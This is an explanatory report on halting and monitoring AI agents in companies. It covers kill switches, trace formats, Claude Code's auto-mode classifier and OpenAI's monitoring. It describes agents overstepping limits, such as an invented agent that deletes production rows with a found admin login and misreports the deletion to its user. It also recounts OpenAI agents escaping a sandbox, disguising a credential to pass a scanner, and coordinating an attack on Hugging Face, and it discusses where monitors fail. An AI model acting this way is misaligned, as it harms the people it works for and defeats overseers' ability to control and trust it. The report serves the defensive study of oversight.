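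Agents that share an AWS role can still be stopped individually, because an administrator can deny one session of the role without affecting the others. In an emergency, this helps only if the company has already given each agent's session a recognisable name. If every session is called "agent", the administrator has to block the whole role.

Agents that start other agents are even harder to stop. A parent agent may replace a child that an administrator stops, and children with their own credentials may keep running after their parent is stopped. It is safer to first remove the permission to start new agents, then stop the parent, and then stop each of its children. The harness has to keep a list of those children as they are started, because an administrator can't easily reconstruct it afterwards.

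Agents without a common parent, like the roughly 1,200 at OpenAI in July 2026, may still share infrastructure, such as a network, a queue, a message board or the account they use to reach the model. Cutting off access to these stops agents that nobody has identified yet, but also many that have done nothing wrong.

The damage a delay can do depends on how many agents are involved. Suppose 40 agents share a credential, someone notices unexpected calls, and it takes ten minutes to find the source. A script making 20 calls a minute will make 200 calls in that time if one agent is running it, and 8,000 if all 40 are. Pausing all of them for those ten minutes loses less than seven hours of agent work, most of which the company can make up later. So briefly pausing the whole group is often better when the agents share a credential, a set of instructions or a message channel, because whatever affected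 one may have affected the rest. Stopping a single agent makes sense when the evidence points to it and it shares none of these with the others.

Pausing agents is much more disruptive if other services depend on them. At a hospital or a payments company, stopping all of the agents may do more harm than one faulty agent would have done. If the agents are grouped in advance, for instance by task, the administrator can stop one group instead of having to choose between a single agent and all of them.

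### What Microsoft's Entra Agent ID can disable

Microsoft has built such groups into Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. In Entra Agent ID, each agent can have its own identity, which an administrator creates from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant that a company deploys separately for North America, South America and several kinds of customer. Each copy has its own identity, but all the identities come from one blueprint, so the administrator can disable one copy or all of them.

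Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three scopes for disabling agent identities. A tenant is one organisation's section of Entra, and a token is the temporary credential that Entra issues.

| Scope | What it blocks | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| One agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Other agents can continue its work |
| One blueprint | New tokens for every agent made from it | A software vendor's blueprint may serve other organisations too |
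| The whole tenant, through access policies | New tokens for all agents with agent identities | The administrator needs several policies to cover every way an agent can sign in |

All three work by refusing new tokens. Entra access tokens normally last between 60 and 90 minutes, and many services accept a token until it expires without checking it with Entra again. If the script in the example held an Entra token with 45 minutes left, disabling the agent might not prevent any of the 900 calls. Some Microsoft services can reject a token early, so the result depends on which system the script is calling. To be sure of stopping the calls, the administrator would also have to remove the agent's permissions in that system or block its network access.

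For the tenant-wide option, Microsoft recommends starting each policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but blocks nothing. Its step-by-step instructions end with the policy still in that mode. This is sensible for planning, but anyone who first uses the option in an emergency has to remember to switch the policy on before it will block anything.

A policy aimed at agent identities also doesn't cover an agent acting on behalf of a signed-in person, because Entra evaluates the person instead. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records this clarification and a warning that disabling a blueprint in all tenants can cause agents in other organisations to fail. Microsoft has a separate policy that prevents agents from acting on people's behalf by stopping people from signing in to them.

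More people can stop an agent than restart it. A sponsor, the person accountable for an agent's purpose, can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. This works well in emergencies because stopping an agent by mistake is usually easier to fix than stopping it too late.

Disabling a blueprint is a better way to stop its agents than deleting it. Microsoft says that after a deletion, Entra removes the child identities in a background task that may run hours or days later. Disabling also keeps all the records for an investigation.

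Microsoft says that other companies' management platforms can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when they act without a signed-in user. A fleet of 1,200 agents there would need at least five blueprints, so disabling one would leave most of the fleet running.

Some agents also have no agent identity for Entra to disable. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may run as ordinary applications, and Microsoft only began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities in September 2026. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities too broadly may lead teams to build agents under ordinary application accounts, where administrators would find them harder to recognise.

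The controls for disabling identities are available now. A policy that disables agents after 90 days without activity was still in preview in November 2026. It would help with forgotten agents, but it would not stop an active agent that is causing damage.

### What CrowdStrike's kill switch does so far

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, part of Falcon Guardian, its software for finding and controlling AI agents inside companies. According to the company's press release, an authorised administrator can use the switch to terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. The software logs each action.

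The release describes the switch as available immediately but says termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". An endpoint is a device such as an employee's laptop. The gateway is a server through which a company routes its AI traffic, so blocking an agent there cuts it off from the model but doesn't end its processes.

By late November, CrowdStrike's own description of the kill switch was narrower. Its *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* defines the switch as a control that cuts off access to chosen AI models and providers through the gateway.

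| Function | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cutting off a chosen model or provider at the gateway | Available |
| Cutting off one type of agent at the gateway | "Coming soon" |
| Terminating the agent on the device where it runs | Announced as coming "soon" |
| Finding agents on cloud workloads, Linux and Kubernetes | "Coming soon" |

The available version therefore stops inference. In the copying script example, it would leave all 900 calls possible. It would also miss agents whose harness connects to the model directly instead of through the gateway, or whose model runs on the same machine.

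CrowdStrike makes much the same argument against its competitors. In a second release on the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) says that tools that only watch the network can't stop an agent's actions, because the agent runs on the endpoint, and can't detect an agent that uses a local model. Falcon Guardian's other controls on the device can check prompts and block some actions inside supported agents, including Claude Code and Codex. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that the September version can also shut down agents that a security team hasn't approved. In November, customers were still waiting for a button that ends an approved agent's processes when it goes wrong.

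Because the switch works by model or provider, a company that cuts off one provider stops every agent that depends on it. Other companies advertise finer control. JetStream Security says in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* that its product halts one agent in seconds and leaves the rest running. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products, including one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. These are the vendors' own claims, and halting an agent "in seconds" may or may not include stopping the scripts it has started.

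Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised a more basic objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. A kill switch is a brake, he said, and "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells threat detection, so Parnes has a commercial reason to stress this, but the examples above support him. However good the switch is, the copying script makes another 20 calls every minute until someone notices. And a switch that can stop a single agent improves on one that stops them all only if the company can tell which agent is responsible.

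Few companies have automated that judgement. PYMNTS reports that in a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11% said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it.

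## Monitoring what an agent does

Before anyone can stop an agent, they have to notice that something is wrong. When an agent works for hours with nobody watching, the person or program that checks on it has to rely on its trace.

### What a trace needs to record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for records of what software does, so that one tool can read the records of many programs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the field names used in records of AI agents. A span records one operation, such as a tool call, and its start and end times. Each span also points to the operation that caused it, so a reader can trace a command back to the request that led to it.

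The table lists what an investigator needs and where the OpenTelemetry format puts it.

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the agent | To ask what the task was | None in the agent conventions |
| Agent and session | To stop the right agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Model version | To find other agents that use the same model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
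| Tool call | To see what kind of action it was | `gen_ai.operation.name`, with the value `execute_tool` |
| Arguments and result | To learn what the action did | Part of `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`, which are off by default |
| Credential used | To know what to revoke | None in the agent conventions |
| Time | To work out the order of events and the time to halt | The span's start and end times |

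A deployer has to add the user and the credential and switch on the message fields. With default settings, a trace may show that an agent ran a shell command at 14:02 but not which command. The format has two model fields because the model that answers a request can differ from the one the harness asked for.

The format is also still changing, and in April 2026 its official status was "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If a company updates only some of its tools, a search for the new name will miss records from the tools it hasn't updated.

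### A short example

In this invented trace, an employee called M. Ruiz has asked an agent to fix a failing billing test. The table leaves out the user, session and model version because they are the same in every row.

| Time | Command | Result | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | `pytest tests/billing` | 1 failed: unexpected rows in `invoices` | `test-db` |
| 09:14:20 | `psql $TEST_DB -c "DELETE FROM invoices WHERE is_test"` | Permission denied | `test-db` |
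| 09:14:41 | `grep -rl DB_URL ~` | `/home/mruiz/ops/prod.env` | None |
| 09:15:03 | `source ~/ops/prod.env && psql $DB_URL -c "DELETE FROM invoices WHERE is_test"` | 1,204 rows deleted | `prod-admin` |
| 09:15:30 | `pytest tests/billing` | 1 failed: unexpected rows in `invoices` | `test-db` |

The agent then reports to Ruiz: "I cleaned up leftover test data, but the test still fails."

The message doesn't mention the production database, the live one customers depend on. The trace shows that the test login lacked permission to delete rows, and that the agent searched Ruiz's home folder for another login and used an administrator's login to delete 1,204 rows. The test then failed in the same way, so those rows were probably not the cause. From the trace, an administrator now knows which credential to revoke and which table to restore from a backup.

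The trace doesn't show why the agent requested the deletion. The commands would be the same whether the model mistook the production database for a second test database or correctly identified it in its reasoning before making the request.

The trace also covers only the agent's own tool calls. In the earlier cloud example, a script could make 900 more calls after the agent lost its model. The trace would show only the command that started the script, and the 900 calls would be only in the storage service's log. Investigators need both records and can match them by credential and time. The `prod-admin` entry in the table might also have to come from the database's log, since a harness doesn't always know which login a command used.

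### Keeping the record

Because Claude Code keeps its trace on the machine where the session runs, an agent with access to the user's files may be able to alter or delete it. It is safer for the harness to send each entry to a separate system as soon as it exists, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent's commands must not have access to that credential. Many cloud storage services also have a write-once setting that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a chosen date. An agent could still stop the records from being sent, so an alarm should go off if they suddenly stop arriving while the agent is running.

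Full traces create a privacy problem because, as OpenTelemetry warns, their message fields are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. If the agent in the example had printed `prod.env` instead of only finding it, the trace would contain the production password, and anyone allowed to read the trace could use it. The harness should remove passwords before it saves an entry and record only the credential's name. OpenTelemetry also lets tools shorten long messages, but the missing text may be evidence an investigator needs. A reasonable compromise is to keep the times, tool names and credential names for a long period, and the full text for a shorter period with fewer people allowed to read it.

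A trace needs much more storage if it saves the same messages repeatedly. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request. If a task has *n* tool calls and each adds *k* kilobytes to the conversation, saving every request in full takes about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes, while saving only the new messages takes *k* × *n*. For 300 tool calls of 2 kilobytes each, that is about 90 megabytes compared with 0.6. Splitting a trace into too many entries can also make it hard to search. Greptime reports that this happened in long conversations with an earlier OpenTelemetry design, which logged each message as a separate event.

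### What each kind of monitor can catch

A complete trace is useful only if someone or something reads it.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The text of a command, a file path or a network address | The same action written another way | Usually before the action |
| Model that checks actions | Tool calls, often with the user's request | Harmful aims behind ordinary-looking actions | Before or after |
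| Human review | Whatever the reviewer opens and reads | Whatever the reviewer skims or never opens | Before, through approval prompts, or after |
| Model that also reads the agent's reasoning | Tool calls, plus the text the agent's model writes before acting | Anything the model doesn't write down | Before or after |

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same result every time. But a rule that blocks any command containing the production database's address would have missed the deletion at 09:15:03, because the deletion command contains the variable `$DB_URL` instead of the address. A rule against opening `prod.env` would have worked, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand.

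A model can compare the agent's action with its task. For example, a request to fix a test doesn't authorise deleting production data, and a model can detect this without a rule about that particular file. However, this check requires extra inference and is sometimes wrong, and text in the trace can mislead the model.

A human reviewer may know things that no trace contains, such as that two databases have confusingly similar names. But only 43 seconds passed between the refused deletion and the successful one. A reviewer who read the trace even a few minutes later could have revoked the login, but it would have been too late to save the rows.

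Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning could help answer questions the example trace leaves open, such as whether the model identified the database as the live one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released in September, says that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch because it can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning along with its actions and their results.

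A blocking monitor delays the agent at every check and has to decide before the action's result is known, whereas an after-the-fact monitor can evaluate a whole sequence of actions. Other systems read the trace while the agent runs and pause the agent when a pattern looks wrong.

### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's auto mode

Users of Claude Code's manual mode are prone to rubber stamping, also called approval fatigue, where they stop reading the requests they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

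Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Stronger evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

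Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the human had approved and missed six that the human had refused. Both the classifier and the human missed another 110.

The experiment probably makes human review look worse than it is on important work. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Even so, a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain by the setting alone.

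Many users had already been avoiding the prompts, so for them the alternative to auto mode was often no check. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 43% of active command-line users had approved every command that starts with a general-purpose language such as Python, an approval that allows almost anything.

#### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. The harness allows tools that only read or search files, and edits inside the project folder. It also follows the user's permission rules, but does not apply any that are broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, subagent launches and changes to files outside the project.

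Anthropic's classifier works in two steps. First, a fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons through the decision before giving a verdict. This limits the extra computing to flagged actions.

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that a dangerous command was safe. It removed the results because they may contain prompt injections, instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page to redirect the agent. A separate program scans the results for these injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

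This means that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the job number came from a search result or the model made it up. By August, Anthropic was giving the classifier more context, such as whether code would be copied to a public destination and whether a Git command would discard unsaved work.

If the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and lets it try a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness prompts the user to decide. In a scripted run with no user present, it ends the process.

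Letting the agent continue after a refusal relies on it not looking for a way round. OpenAI tested this with Codex's auto-review, a similar check on commands that run outside the sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get past a refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. Astra never did so in the same test. A limit on repeated refusals guards against this only if the classifier recognises each new attempt.

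#### How often it is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both steps together.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

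The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

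In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports that auto mode let through 81% of risky actions in an outside test of 128 scenarios. This isn't comparable with the 17%, because the testers deliberately chose scenarios where the user's permission was unclear, which is the classifier's known weakness. The 81% also includes many risky changes that never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. Anthropic allows those edits because the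 user can review them in Git, but that is little protection if another program acts on an edited file before the user looks.

Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting a set Anthropic never had access to.

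Prompt injection tests gave better results but are weaker evidence of how well the classifier works. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

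Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

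### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Auto mode mostly judges one action at a time. In 2026, OpenAI moved towards monitoring whole sequences of actions, after a model it was testing did things that the company's existing checks weren't designed to handle. OpenAI ran the monitors itself and is the source of every figure in this account.

OpenAI already monitored its employees' coding agents and some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. It focused on the uses it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

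#### The July pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, employees had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

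In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a credential in the model's command. The model then disguised the credential, and stated in its reasoning and its messages to the user that it did so to get past the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable on its own. The scanner examined commands one at a time, so it could not detect what the sequence was leading to.

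OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the work and let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, meaning those that went against what the user or OpenAI intended, and that all the misses were low-severity. It doesn't give the number of replays or the share caught. One of the misses was the command `kill -9 -1`, which sends the kill signal to every process the user is allowed to end. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran, so the low-severity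 rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the risk.

OpenAI then restored limited access. In July, it said it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, though it was relying on the monitors being tested to detect any.

#### The August extension

OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026), the new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

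Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages its safety, security and research staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

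If both steps take their full time, an agent can continue for an hour after the system first detects the problem. The schedule suits problems that build up slowly, but it is too slow to stop a single command that deletes a database.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing as running it, though the amount varies widely between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* relies on the same estimate.

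#### Astra and the 54,000 tasks

In September OpenAI extended this monitoring to its customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For programs that use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

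OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports a simulation on internal coding tasks. According to the system card, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks, kept each conversation up to its final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the results of their commands, and a monitor rated each outcome from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off a monitoring system.

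| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received a level 3 flag in about one task in 1,600, so a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six a day. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it set up an hourly helper with far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off the requirement to approve each action. Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall,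 but more for searching for credentials.

The gap between 73 and 34 is too large to be due to chance, but better behaviour may not explain all of it. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test more often, and a model may behave differently when its reasoning identifies a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

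A weakness in the monitor is harder to rule out, because the monitor judged behaviour by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in adversarial tests. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less, which the simulation can't distinguish from better behaviour.

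## Deciding when to stop an agent

After a monitor raises an alert, a person or a program still has to act on it to stop the agent. Whether they act well depends on rules, which should be written beforehand and need to cover what counts as a reason to step in, who may do it, how long they have, and what happens if nobody answers.

### From an alert to a decision

In August 2026, OpenAI set a rule for its own training and testing that staff must pause an activity if they are still unsure after 30 minutes whether an alarm is false. If staff instead had to be sure of harm before pausing, an agent could keep working while they argued at length about what its trace means.

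The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that OpenAI's process still relies on people. It therefore works only if somebody responds when paged. In case nobody does, a company can set a timer that suspends the agent unless a named person cancels it. The timer will sometimes suspend a harmless agent overnight, but that usually does less damage than letting a harmful one run until morning. Even within one product, a lack of response can have opposite effects. Claude Code's permission prompts wait indefinitely, while its timed questions don't.

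Whoever decides whether to stop an agent also needs to know about earlier warnings. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains the July decision. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the board and treated the problem as a security fault in a shared server. The May observations would have given them a much stronger reason to stop the tests.

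An approval is a weak safeguard if another agent can give it, so a harness should accept approvals only through a channel that agents can't write to. During the attack, one agent paused after noting in its reasoning that the task didn't authorise harm to outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

### Responses short of a full stop

Few alerts justify stopping everything at once. The table lists six responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, each with a hypothetical case where it would be appropriate.

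| Response | A case that suits it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The agent is about to delete a folder that the user never mentioned | Nobody answers, or the user approves without reading |
| Block one action | One command would publish private code, but the rest of the task is ordinary | The agent tries another route |
| Slow the agent | The agent is sending customers normal-looking e-mails at ten times its usual rate | Any harm continues at a lower rate |
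| Remove a capability | An agent that only needs to read a database starts changing it | The agent finds another credential |
| Pause | A long run contains several odd steps, none of them clearly harmful | Programs that the agent started keep running |
| Stop | The agent is copying customer records to an unknown address | The company loses work, and some changes may be half-finished |

Slowing an agent limits how much it can do during a review. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute makes 600 during a 30-minute review, but only 60 if the harness holds it to two a minute. This helps when each call does a little harm, such as sending an unwanted e-mail, but hardly helps when a single call could delete a database.

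Removing a capability works only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. After the 5 July alert, OpenAI's security team blocked a route that agents had used to gain extra permissions and removed exposed credentials. The team later rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet.

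The responder also has to choose how much to stop. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Two members of Congress proposed a similar range of measures in July 2026. Their bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

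### Steering the agent to a safe alternative

The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be a last resort and that it is usually better to guide the agent back to its task. Check Point calls this agentic steering, according to the Finnish technology news site ETN. A monitor compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. In the earlier billing example, the harness could have offered to reset the test database after the deletion was refused, before the agent looked for another login.

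Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has taken control of it, for instance through planted instructions, because a person can't react fast enough. It recommends steering an agent that pursues a legitimate task too stubbornly, a problem it considers much more common than hijacking.

In Check Point's experiments, offering agents a safe alternative to a dangerous action prevented attacks about as well as blocking the action. Agents offered an alternative also finished their tasks almost as often as agents with no security controls. Check Point sells security products and ran the tests in a research environment, so its results show that the idea is promising but not how well it would work in a company.

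OpenAI's findings support Check Point's diagnosis, though they don't show whether its remedy works. The agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some took riskier approaches as they reasoned more. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. For such tasks, the safe alternative may simply be to let the agent report failure.

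Steering requires the monitor to have a safe alternative to suggest and to be able to tell a stubborn agent from a hijacked one. The commands in a trace can look the same in both cases. When the monitor can't tell which it is and the next action could do serious damage, pausing the agent is safer than steering it.

### Limits set in advance

A limit on time, spending or number of actions can stop an agent even when every monitor has missed the problem, because nobody has to judge whether the agent is doing harm.

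OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a good reason to limit how much an agent can reason. OpenAI had given its agents a range of reasoning allowances, some far larger than those in its public products, and found that agents with larger allowances could be more likely to join the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and those 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it. A tighter limit would probably have ended many of these runs sooner, but it would also have made the evaluation less informative, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do.

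Each kind of limit has a gap:

- **Number of actions.** A harness that counts tool calls would count the copying script in the earlier cloud example as one action, although the script could make 900 more requests.
- **Spending.** A cap on the cost of inference doesn't cover machines that the agent rents through the company's cloud account.
- **Time.** A clock that stops only the model leaves background programs running.

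A company can base its time limits on how long similar jobs have taken. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions with its agents. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. The previous October, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand was under 25 minutes. A one-hour limit would therefore have affected fewer than one turn in a thousand. Those turns may include some of the most valuable work, so it makes sense for the harness to pause the agent at the limit and let someone extend the time.

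Deployers can also put a deadline in the agent's instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, along with the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. But a written deadline can be lost like any other typed instruction, so the harness should also enforce its own. OpenAI's security advice to companies similarly recommends limiting an agent's access to what the task needs and enforcing those limits before harm occurs.

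### Nine real alerts among 509

False alarms largely determine how severe the response to an alert should be. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second check then reviews every alert and keeps 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful actions missed |
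|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| After the second check | 9 × 0.9 ≈ 8 | 500 × 0.02 = 10 | About 45% | About 2 |

Because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, even a 0.5% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. At five minutes per alert, the first monitor's 509 alerts would take about 42 hours to review, more than five people could finish in an eight-hour day. The 18 alerts left after the second check would take an hour and a half, but adding that check means the company misses roughly one more harmful action a day.

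By the same figures, if every alert from the first monitor automatically stopped an agent, the company would make about 56 wrong stops for each right one. Automatic stops would then be worthwhile only if a right stop prevented at least 56 times as much damage as a wrong stop caused. After the second check, the ratio of wrong stops to right ones would fall to about 1.2.

#### When both checks make the same mistakes

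This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, so a mistake by the first doesn't make the same mistake by the second more likely. But two similar models may well share weaknesses. For example, both might flag a routine job that deletes old backups as sabotage. If 100 of the 500 false alarms come from such jobs and the second check keeps them all, it passes on 108 false alerts instead of 10, and only about 7% of the remaining alerts are real.

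Shared weaknesses affect missed actions differently. The second check reviews only the actions the first flagged, so it can't catch the harmful action that the first missed. If both checks tend to miss the same subtle actions, the nine that the first flagged are the obvious ones, and the second may flag all nine too.

The danger is greater when a company runs two monitors and acts if either raises an alert. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% of harmful actions would together miss 1%, or one every ten days in the example. Two monitors that miss the same actions would still miss one a day.

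Anthropic's tests of a monitor suggest that shared errors are a serious problem. According to Axios, the company reported testing the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught each of the other 12 at least once, so it succeeded in at least 92 of the 400 trials, or 23%. If every trial had an independent 23% chance of success, only about three attacks, rather than 20, would have escaped all ten trials (40 × 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 3). Running the same monitor again therefore seems to help little with the attacks it tends to miss. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the database's own log, or a different method, such as a fixed rule.

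### How often users step in

Anthropic's study also measured how often people choose to intervene. New Claude Code users let the agent work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

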